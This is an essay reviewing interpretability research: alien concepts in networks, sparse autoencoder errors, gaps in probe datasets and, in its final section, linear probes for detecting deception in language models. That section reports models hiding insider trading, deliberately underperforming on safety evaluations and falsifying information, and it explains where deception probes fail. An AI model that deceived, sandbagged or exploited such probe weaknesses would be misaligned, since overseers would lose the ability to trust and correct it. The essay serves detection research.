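Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images altered to fool a classifier contain real evidence for the wrong class. They made imperceptible changes to training images so that an existing classifier would assign them a chosen class, then used that class as the label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. When the classes were chosen at random, only the patterns added by these changes could help to predict the labels. New classifiers trained on these images still worked on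 normal ones. Ilyas and colleagues called the patterns non-robust features because they predict the class well but a tiny change to the image can disrupt them.

Later work narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are less useful than ordinary ones, since networks can't learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one network and provide no information about the data.

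The original experiment remains good evidence that images contain useful patterns for which people have no names. It's weaker evidence that networks have alien concepts, because the "cat" pattern might be hundreds of unrelated regularities in the pixels rather than something a network represents as a unit. People's inability to see the pattern is also a limit of eyesight, which needn't stop them from understanding it, just as they understand ultraviolet light well without seeing it.

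### New words for a model's concepts

Schut and colleagues taught their concepts through examples, so the concepts didn't need names. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for such concepts. A new word would remind people that a machine's version of a concept such as sentiment may differ from their own. A good word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that combinations of existing words may be able to describe anything, but they argue that long descriptions are a poor substitute. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument for new words, but it implies that a missing word is an inconvenience rather than a barrier to understanding.

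They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers the model converts the word into before processing it. The training uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Users can then put the word in ordinary requests.

In one experiment, Google's model Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked to be extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma produced answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked to be extremely not "good". The word had captured part of Gemma's own standard, but the researchers could easily describe what they learned from it in English, for example that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores.

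In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly. They trained words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. On average, a word closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The model could also describe what the words meant to it without having been given a definition. Replacing the words with summaries of these descriptions closed 83% of the gap.

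When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had trained Gemini on the new word. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. The models use the word in a way people wouldn't expect, but the concept is just brevity.

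The researchers came closest to a machine's own concept when they trained a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the trained word, against 28% when it saw five examples in the prompt instead. People can define this property exactly, but they would struggle to recognize it by reading the answers. Because the researchers chose the property in advance, they showed that a new word can express a difficult concept, but they haven't yet used one to discover a concept that humans lack.

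### Do capable models converge on the same concepts?

There are also reasons to expect few alien features. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, holds that the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on things around it. Any system, whether a person or a neural network, that has to predict such effects with limited resources should therefore learn a concept like temperature.

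*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a related claim about existing models. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same inputs as similar, and it hypothesizes that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Chess provides some support. AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be read from its activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another strong chess model. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. They describe this as a drift towards "alien representations". But deeper layers might discard information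 that the model no longer needs to choose a move, and a probe's failure to find a human concept doesn't show what is there instead.

The broader evidence for convergence depends on how researchers measure similarity. One method lists each input's nearest neighbours in each of two models and counts how many appear in both lists. With 1,000 inputs and 10 neighbours each, unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance (10/999). Other methods compare how all the activations vary together, and their chance level can be much higher.

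Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that this chance level rises with the number of units relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often search every pair of layers and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more opportunities to match by luck. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, which can make them appear to converge even if they don't.

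To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs for one model, so that its response to a dog might be paired with the other model's response to a bridge. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The same inputs were still neighbours in both models, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

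Shuffling can't correct for the choice of inputs. Suppose one model represents animals, vehicles and a property with no human name, while another represents only animals and vehicles. If the unnamed property is the same in every test picture, the two models will appear to agree perfectly. Comparing a vision model with a language model also requires paired inputs, such as captioned photographs, which favour content that people can describe. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists the effect of the input data as an open puzzle about the hypothesis.

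Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show what their shared features represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) bases this objection on what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If two models respond in the same way to dogs and to foxes at dusk, they may both represent dogs and make the same mistake, or they may both represent a wider category that includes some foxes. A similarity score can't distinguish these possibilities. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but denies that they are converging on reality itself, because events in the world aren't representations.

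Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could converge on the same distinction even if humans have no concept for it. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between humans and machines to widen as models surpass people at more tasks. That seems plausible where a model's advantage comes from new ideas, as it may in AlphaZero's case, but less so where it comes from speed or memory.

### Could a concept be beyond human understanding?

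Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that some properties of a model can't be described. They define a property as any set of the model's possible internal states. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many sets of them. But the finite descriptions in any language can be listed, so there are only countably many. Some properties must therefore have no description.

A real computer has a finite number of states, *N*, so there are 2ᴺ possible properties of those states. Each property can in principle be described by listing the states that have it, but the list may be impossibly long. With only 1,000 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ properties, and fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of them can be described in 100 binary digits or fewer.

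The argument is valid, but it shows little about what models understand. Nearly all of these sets are arbitrary, like a random selection of grains of sand. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that only properties a model reliably uses should count as representations, and a counting argument can't show that any of those properties are indescribable. The same calculation applies to the states of a human brain, and it would be odd to conclude that people have concepts they can't understand.

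Their argument about search bias is more persuasive because it applies even to methods without labels. Researchers often judge those methods by whether the results make sense to them. Barez and colleagues also say the search for concepts that don't fit human categories is underexplored. The familiarity of the concepts found so far is therefore weak evidence that models have no unfamiliar ones. It doesn't suggest that they have any, though, and the examples in *Xeno-Interpretability* are hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch that changes a program's result. People might call what these share a broken expectation, although the model's category could be more specific.

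Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in words, then reconstruct the activations from those descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), the reconstructions capture about 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models. The remaining variance doesn't necessarily represent content that can't be put into words, because each description consists of only four or five short fragments, and a longer one might capture more.

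The 60 to 80% hasn't necessarily been explained either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a model that saw only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, could reconstruct 64% of the variance. A description that quotes the text can therefore score well without explaining how the model under study processed it. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

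Whether any concept is beyond human understanding also depends on what counts as understanding. If understanding a concept requires a short definition in existing words, people may not understand some of AlphaZero's concepts, even though grandmasters seem to have learned to use them. A more practical standard is being able to predict when a feature will be active and what changing it will do. Pierucci and colleagues propose studying unnamed features this way, by locating them, altering them and measuring the effects. People could meet this standard with instruments and computers, even for a feature whose full description is too long to remember.

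They suggest looking for features that have stable effects but get weak or inconsistent descriptions. Finding one would be good evidence that people have no suitable word for it yet, but not that they could never understand it. Grandmasters' scores fell on two concepts, but four puzzles before study and about four after are too few to tell whether a concept can be learned.

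## How can investigators estimate what a probe dataset has missed?

Investigators have to estimate indirectly how many features a probe dataset has missed, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a brain or a model. The simplest estimate comes from the size of the sample.

### How common could an unseen concept be?

Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has gone well for every patient so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warn that zero complications in *n* patients doesn't mean zero risk. If *n* is above 30, the 95% confidence interval for the risk has an upper limit of about 3/*n*.

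The rule follows from a short calculation. If a concept appears in a fraction *p* of all inputs, the probability that *n* random samples all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a concept more common than that would probably have appeared in the sample. The approximation is very close to the exact value, which *The First Positive* (2022), a paper that applies the rule to false positives in medical testing, gives as 2.9954/*n* for *n* = 13,000.

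If investigators draw 10,000 random tokens from a model's training text and none involves a certain concept, they can be 95% confident that the concept's frequency is below 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. In a trillion tokens of training text, that still allows up to 300 million occurrences. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion random tokens without the concept, and it could still occur up to a thousand times in the trillion. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders on 500 million tokens. A random sample of that size has a 61% chance of missing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

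A hand-picked probe dataset gives no such bound, because the calculation assumes that every draw has probability *p* of including the concept. When people choose the inputs, that probability depends on what they thought of. Ten thousand prompts about cooking may contain no chess even if chess makes up a tenth of the training text, and adding more cooking prompts wouldn't fix this. A random sample from the wrong source has a similar limit, since random photographs from ImageNet can only bound how often something appears in ImageNet.

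The samples also have to be independent. For a concept that tends to fill a whole document, 10,000 tokens from ten long documents are closer to ten samples than to 10,000. The concept must also be recognized when it appears, so if labelling catches only one occurrence in ten, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. An alien feature has no bound, because nobody could tell whether a sample contained it.

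### How much of the response is unexplained?

Investigators don't need to name a feature to notice that their description of a system leaves something out. They can use the description to predict responses and measure the error. In a brain, part of that error is noise that no model could predict. Researchers estimate the noise by repeating stimuli, then calculate

fraction of explainable variance explained = 1 − (*E* − *N*) / (*V* − *N*)

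where *V* is the total variance of the responses, *N* is the variance between repeats of the same stimulus, and *E* is the model's mean squared error. If *V* is 10, *N* is 6 and *E* is 7, the explainable variance is 4 and the model misses 1 of it, so the score is 0.75. Without the correction for noise, the same model would seem to explain only 30% of the variance.

In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) showed more than 30,000 natural images to each of six mice and repeated 500 test images up to ten times. They fitted a small network, or "minimodel", to each V1 neuron. The minimodels captured 71% of the explainable variance on average, compared with 31% for a model that is linear apart from its final step.

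On older recordings from monkeys, the minimodels captured 56%. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, who made those recordings, had captured about half in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019). So part of what was unexplained in 2019 was due to the model, and the same may be true of what the minimodels leave unexplained.

These scores exclude many neurons. Du and colleagues recorded 29,608 but analysed only the 14,504 for which the test images could account for at least 15% of the variance. Cadena and colleagues used the same rule and kept 166 of 262. Some of the excluded neurons may just be noisy, but a neuron whose preferred stimulus wasn't among the test images would look noisy too. If we count every excluded neuron as unexplained, as Olshausen did in his estimate for V1, the minimodels account for about 35% of the mouse recordings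 (0.71 × 14,504/29,608).

An artificial network normally gives the same activation each time for the same input, so investigators have no noise to subtract. For a sparse autoencoder, the unexplained share is the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. This share can vary greatly between layers of one model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports 6% at the first layer and 53% at layer 22 for the prompts it used.

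In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear formula to predict the autoencoders' reconstruction error from the original activations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Depending on the autoencoder, the formula explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, averaged over dimensions. This suggests that autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions.

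In the middle layers, the part of the error that the formula couldn't predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew. Larger autoencoders also struggled mostly with the same passages as smaller ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, quotes the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317

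On this curve, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 latents to about a million reduces the unexplained share from 31% to 22%, and no dictionary would get it below 18.6%. According to the review, this floor is an extrapolation, and other methods might not have it. When Engels and colleagues restored either part of the error to the activations, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

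### Why a small error isn't reassuring

Reconstruction error is an average over all inputs, so missing a rare feature hardly changes it. Suppose an autoencoder leaves 20% of the variance unexplained before we count a missed feature that appears on one token in a million. If missing that feature adds an error on that token as large as the average variance per token, the unexplained share rises to only 20.0001%, even if the feature makes the model insert a security flaw into a program. Most of the designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data explained much of the variance but missed the rarer features.

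One very large signal can have a similar effect. Delisle and Tan (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) studied models in which a few activations are so large that most of the variance lies along one direction. Earlier work found that these values can be mostly independent of the input. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this direction held about 99.9% of the variance. Autoencoders reproduced it almost perfectly and so explained 99.96% of the total variance, but they left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. Reporting the error with and without the dominant direction would reveal this gap.

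Researchers also use words like "unexplained" for different quantities. The review lists three results from Anthropic's models and tools. Autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the activation variance unexplained. In a smaller model, 39% of the influence that researchers traced from input to output passed through reconstruction errors. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers felt they had a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These figures can't be converted into one another, and none is an estimate of how many features are missing.

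### Does the description hold for other stimuli?

Researchers usually test a description on inputs they set aside at random from the original dataset. These inputs have the same gaps as the rest of the dataset, so the test can't reveal those gaps. A second dataset that was built differently is more informative. For example, half of one network's unit labels differed between ADE20k and Pascal.

Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, show that a model's score on randomly chosen test images can overstate how well it predicts neural responses to other kinds of images. They recorded responses to 8,233 images in seven monkeys, mainly from the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. In one test, they held out the quarter of the images with the highest contrast and fitted models to the rest. They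 did the same for hue and three other simple properties. The models scored only 20 to 66% as high on the held-out images as on randomly chosen ones. Predictions tended to be worse the further the test images were from the nearest training image, as measured using a network trained to recognize objects. Investigators can measure this distance before recording anything, so they can use it to choose a second dataset that really differs from the first.

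Larger changes in the stimuli can reduce a model's accuracy more. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, fitted models of V4 neurons to pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. The models predicted 85% of recording sites well on new pictures of this kind, but only 38% on computer-optimized abstract patterns. A model fitted to the abstract patterns predicted those better but hardly transferred to the object pictures, so neither dataset could replace the other.

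A model trained on one type of stimulus can also predict responses to others. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained the core of a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos. They then adapted it to new mice, again using only natural videos, and it predicted those mice's responses to moving stripes, flashing dots and noise. With 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses to moving stripes was above 0.55, after correction for noise in the responses. Models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour of video to do as well. Some failures of transfer may therefore be due to too little data rather than the wrong kind.

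If a description of a feature fails on a second dataset, investigators know that it was too specific, though they may not know why. A description that holds on both datasets is weaker evidence about what is missing, because both could have the same gap. For example, two collections of English web pages could both lack the kind of conversation in which the feature appears.

When investigators suspect a particular gap, they can build the second dataset to fill it. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general collection. They then fine-tuned an existing autoencoder on this text. Its latents covered more of the rare words in physics papers than those of an autoencoder fine-tuned on general text.

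Repeated training on the original 9,200 tokens improved performance on physics papers but worsened it on physics instructions, which have a different format. A test on papers alone would have shown only the improvement.

### Searching for the missing input

If a unit never activates on a probe dataset, investigators can try to synthesize an input that activates it, as neuroscientists do to find the input that most excites a biological neuron. In an artificial network, investigators can optimize the input directly on the unit instead of on a model of it. This is harder with text than with images, because words can't change by tiny amounts.

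A search of this kind can show that a unit responds to something outside the probe dataset. If it finds nothing, an effective input may still exist, because the search can get stuck at a weak response that every small change to the input would weaken further. Starting from many different points reduces this risk but can't eliminate it.

The inputs that a search finds can mislead in other ways. Ren and Bashivan's result shows why researchers who optimize images on a model of a neuron also need to test them on the real neuron. In an artificial network, the optimized image does activate the unit being studied, but it may combine patterns that never occur together in practice. It then shows what can activate the unit, which may be very different from what usually does. Investigators can check for this problem by looking for ordinary inputs that resemble the optimized image and produce a similar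 activation.

A silent latent does not always indicate a gap in the probe dataset. According to the review, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were live. The others may have stopped learning during training rather than respond only to rare inputs, and an image or text optimized for a latent that stopped learning would reveal little about the model.

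For autoencoders, it's often simpler to search existing text for passages with unusually large reconstruction errors. Investigators can do this with a small autoencoder, which takes less compute, because large and small autoencoders reconstruct mostly the same passages poorly. They can then read those passages and look for features missing from the dictionary. This method finds features that cause large errors, which aren't necessarily the ones that most affect the model's behaviour.

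### Changing the feature

Investigators can test whether a feature matters by changing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. The result depends on how they change the feature. Suppose an activation is 10, the autoencoder reconstructs it as 8, and one latent contributes 3 of that 8. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction minus that latent gives 5, but 2 of the drop from 10 is reconstruction error. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) instead subtracts the latent's contribution from the original activation, which gives 7 and keeps the 2 that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

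Interventions can show that part of a representation matters even when it accounts for little of the variance. In one experiment that the review describes, researchers divided a model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part, a few directions that strongly affect which words the model is likely to produce, held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped this part for the corresponding part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest had this effect in only 5%. The result comes from a single self-published report on proprietary models, but it shows how a description could capture over 90% of the variance and miss most of what affects the answer.

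A large effect from subtracting a latent can be misleading too. Delisle and Tan found that several latents often jointly reconstruct the dominant direction. Suppose two latents contribute (1, 2) and (1, −2), which add up to (2, 0). Subtracting the first leaves (1, −2), which changes the second coordinate from zero to −2. The model may then perform much worse even though the latent doesn't correspond to any feature of the model.

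In GPT-2, removing one latent could raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 17%. Yet 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second training run. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 had a match in the affected models. Investigators should therefore check that an important latent recurs across training runs before interpreting the effect of removing it.

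The most demanding predictions are about inputs that the probe dataset didn't include. Muhamed and colleagues used a classifier trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could distinguish the professions by gender alone. If they had found the latents for gender, removing them should have made the classifier more accurate on female professors and male nurses. With their specialized autoencoders, accuracy for the worst-classified group rose by 12.5%. However, they used biographies from all four groups to choose which latents to remove, so the test wasn't fully independent.

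An intervention requires a candidate feature, so it can't reveal one that nobody has found. But investigators can replace all the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and look for the inputs on which the model's behaviour changes most. On those inputs, the autoencoder has left out something the model uses.

### A joined procedure and its cost

These checks work best in an order that lets each one supply inputs for the next:

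1. Draw a random sample from the inputs that the conclusion is meant to cover, and calculate 3/*n* for each important concept that doesn't appear in it.
2. Fit the description and measure the unexplained share, with any dominant direction reported separately. Read the inputs with the largest errors.
3. Repeat the analysis on a second dataset that includes what the first one lacked, with several training runs on each.
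4. Search for inputs that activate the units that are still silent or poorly explained, and look for ordinary inputs that have the same effect.
5. Write down what should happen when each important feature changes, then test it on inputs from every earlier step.

Investigators can estimate how much this procedure misses by first running it on a system whose features they know. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations and measures how much variance a dictionary explains and how well its latents match the true features. Models trained on chess games are a more realistic test, and researchers still know the board position at every move. The review reports that the best dictionaries for such models scored 0.48 out of 1 for how well single latents tracked known board properties. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed information that was in the activations. Audits of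 models with planted objectives apply the same idea to features that matter for safety.

The computing time needed for a small language model is modest. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre chip, to train each autoencoder. At that rate, three training runs on each of two datasets would take 72 hours for one layer. A standard set of eight tests takes about 110 minutes per autoencoder on a cheaper chip, plus a one-time setup of two and a half hours, so testing all six would take about 13.5 hours. Training six autoencoders for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers would take 1,872 hours, or 78 days, on one A100.

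Larger models require far more computation. The review reports that producing a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. None of these figures includes the time people spend reading passages, building the second dataset and writing down predictions.

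## What does this mean for detecting deception in AI models?

A model that successfully deceives its developers looks honest in its outputs, so researchers have tried to detect deception from activations. The usual tool is a deception probe, a linear probe trained on examples labelled honest or deceptive. Because it depends on a probe dataset and a label set, it has the same limits as other labelled methods. Its labels are also harder to assign than those for most image probes, because people often can't tell whether a model's answer is deceptive, whereas they can usually agree on whether a photograph contains a sofa.

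### How a deception probe works

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain how to build it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. In both cases, they insert the same statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as the model's answer. They collect the activations at every token except the last five, which might reveal whether the statement is true, and train a classifier to predict which instruction the model received.

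The model doesn't lie in these examples. Its answers are identical under both instructions, so the probe can only learn how an instruction to be deceptive changes the activations. To score a new response, researchers average the probe's output over the response's tokens. They set the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary, harmless responses exceed it (a 1% false-positive rate).

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe in scenarios where a model hid insider trading, deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation, or played a character with a reason to lie. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the probe tends to score honest responses higher. Natarajan and colleagues cite values above 0.96 for the insider-trading and safety-evaluation tests.

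The reported detection rate was at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. But when Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*, they could match this rate only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the harmless responses, instead of first averaging the scores within each response. With a corrected threshold, the detection rate on the role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

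Whether these rates are good enough depends on how common deception is. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe that detects 73.2% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of the others would catch 73 deceptive responses and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 7% of the responses it flags would be deceptive.

A probe can also have a high AUROC but a low detection rate when few false positives are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects when AI agents falsify information, but the probe caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate and 56.8% at 2%. The agents used Google's Gemini, while the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, run on the agents' transcripts. The result therefore shows that one model's activations can reveal falsification in another's transcript, not that a probe can detect it from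 the internal state of the model that did it.

Goldowsky-Dill's probe also flags responses that deceive nobody. Natarajan and colleagues found that it flagged many pieces of fiction. In another case, a model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe scored the answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe wrongly flags answers when a model tells the truth in a role where it is expected to lie.

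That example came from MASK, a dataset of prompts that put models under pressure to lie. On the part of MASK that covers known facts, the probe's AUROC was only 0.374. Some of the poor results may be specific to the model Natarajan and colleagues used, Gemma 2 9B, which is much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the earlier lie-detection work that Cooney and colleagues describe.

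They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. The result would also fit a probe that detects what kind of character the model has been told to play. Noël found that directions that are supposed to show whether a model is being tested depend on wording in a similar way.

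Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best probe for each of ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but this required knowing the results in advance. A single probe chosen on separate examples reached 0.721. On artificial datasets for each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the best three in 8 of 16 cases. Chance would give about 3 of 16, so knowing what kind of deception to expect helps, but not reliably.

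### What the probe may learn instead

Several properties tend to change together when a model lies. The answer is false, and it is usually less likely than the true one. The model may be following an instruction to lie or play a character, and its tone may change. Lying also goes against its training to be honest. A probe can use any of these properties to separate lies from honest answers in its training examples.

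Suppose one unit has an activation of 1 for false answers and 0 otherwise, and another has an activation of 1 for answers that break an instruction and 0 otherwise. If every lie in the training data is false and also breaks an instruction, lies have activations of (1, 1) and honest answers have (0, 0). A probe with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 separates them perfectly. But it gives a false answer that follows instructions (1, 0) a score of 0.2 and a true answer that breaks them (0, 1) a score of 0.8, so it ranks the true answer as more deceptive.

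Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran this test on earlier probes. They posed a sum and asked for the answer in square brackets, then supplied either the correct answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the probes had an AUROC below 0.4. The exception scored 0.956 only because its direction was often reversed, and it scored 0.000 on another test.

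They also asked three models factual questions while the models played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the easier version of the test, true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the character's instructions. In the harder version, the researchers placed both answers after those instructions. The table shows the AUROC of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

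| Training examples | Different instructions | Same instructions | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Some of its training examples instructed the model to give the wrong answer, then supplied either the wrong answer or the right one. In these examples, the right answer violated the instruction and was unlikely, so the probe could not use obedience or likelihood as a substitute for truth.

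Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the team's tests for specific confounds, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

The two teams also disagree about what a good probe should do. Von Klinski and colleagues count the claims a model makes while playing a flat-earther as lies, because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant and may mislead users whatever the reason. Natarajan and colleagues consider it a mistake for a probe to flag harmless role-play. A probe can't meet both standards, so researchers have to decide what they want to detect before they can say how well a probe works.

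### Which examples are really deceptive?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't have enough examples they can label with confidence. The paper concerns strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A stick insect misleads predators without strategy, as does an opossum that plays dead by instinct. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflex. Its activations need not resemble those of a model that plans to mislead her.

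Role-play also makes it unclear whether a model's false statement is deceptive. In one MASK scenario, a model plays a guard whom the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but it also described its own rigid posture and blank expression, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked what job the person writing such prompts probably had, it often suggested AI safety research. The model may not have been trying to deceive anyone, just as a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't trying to deceive the reader.

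A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity. If Gemini believed the prompt, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

In another test, a user said a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer and then explained that it had done so deliberately. A deceptive model would not have disclosed this. The wrong answer may have been an attempt to refuse while obeying an instruction to reply with a single letter.

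Cooney and colleagues found more basic errors in a later dataset of this type. An automated check of responses from Llama 3.3 70B disagreed with 13% of the labels for honest answers and 34% of those for lies. The checker can make mistakes too, but labelling errors on this scale would make any detector's score hard to interpret. A perfect detector would be marked wrong on the mislabelled examples, and a detector of role-play could score well if most of the "lies" were role-play.

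Researchers can avoid judging motives by looking for any statement that the model believes is false. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also consider using a model's written reasoning to decide whether it meant to deceive, which works when the model writes down its plan. But if researchers label all the remaining responses as honest, they can't tell whether a probe would detect deception that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning.

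### Can a probe recognize a different kind of lie?

*Liars' Bench*, by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), tests whether detectors work on lies with different subjects and motives. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, in seven datasets. In one dataset, the model answers questions about whether it knows some piece of hazardous information. Only a probe trained on the benchmark could detect those lies. A language model that read the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it failed on this dataset because the text doesn't show what the model being tested knows.

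Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, measured transfer to four of the datasets with Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters. The table compares the AUROC of a probe trained on other examples with that of one trained on part of the same dataset, both using a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model:

| What the model lies about | Trained on other examples | Trained on the same dataset |
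|---|---|---|
| Its own identity | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The activations contain information that separates lies from honest answers in every dataset, but the probe trained on the other examples didn't learn to use it. The comparison is slightly uneven because the probes in the last column read the model's activations after a follow-up question about deception. These probes may also rely on confounds within each dataset, since their training and test examples come from the same source.

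An AUROC of 0.13 is far below chance, so the probe found a strong pattern, and reversing its scores would give 0.87. But an investigator would need labelled examples of this kind of lie to know to reverse them, and could use those examples to train a better probe.

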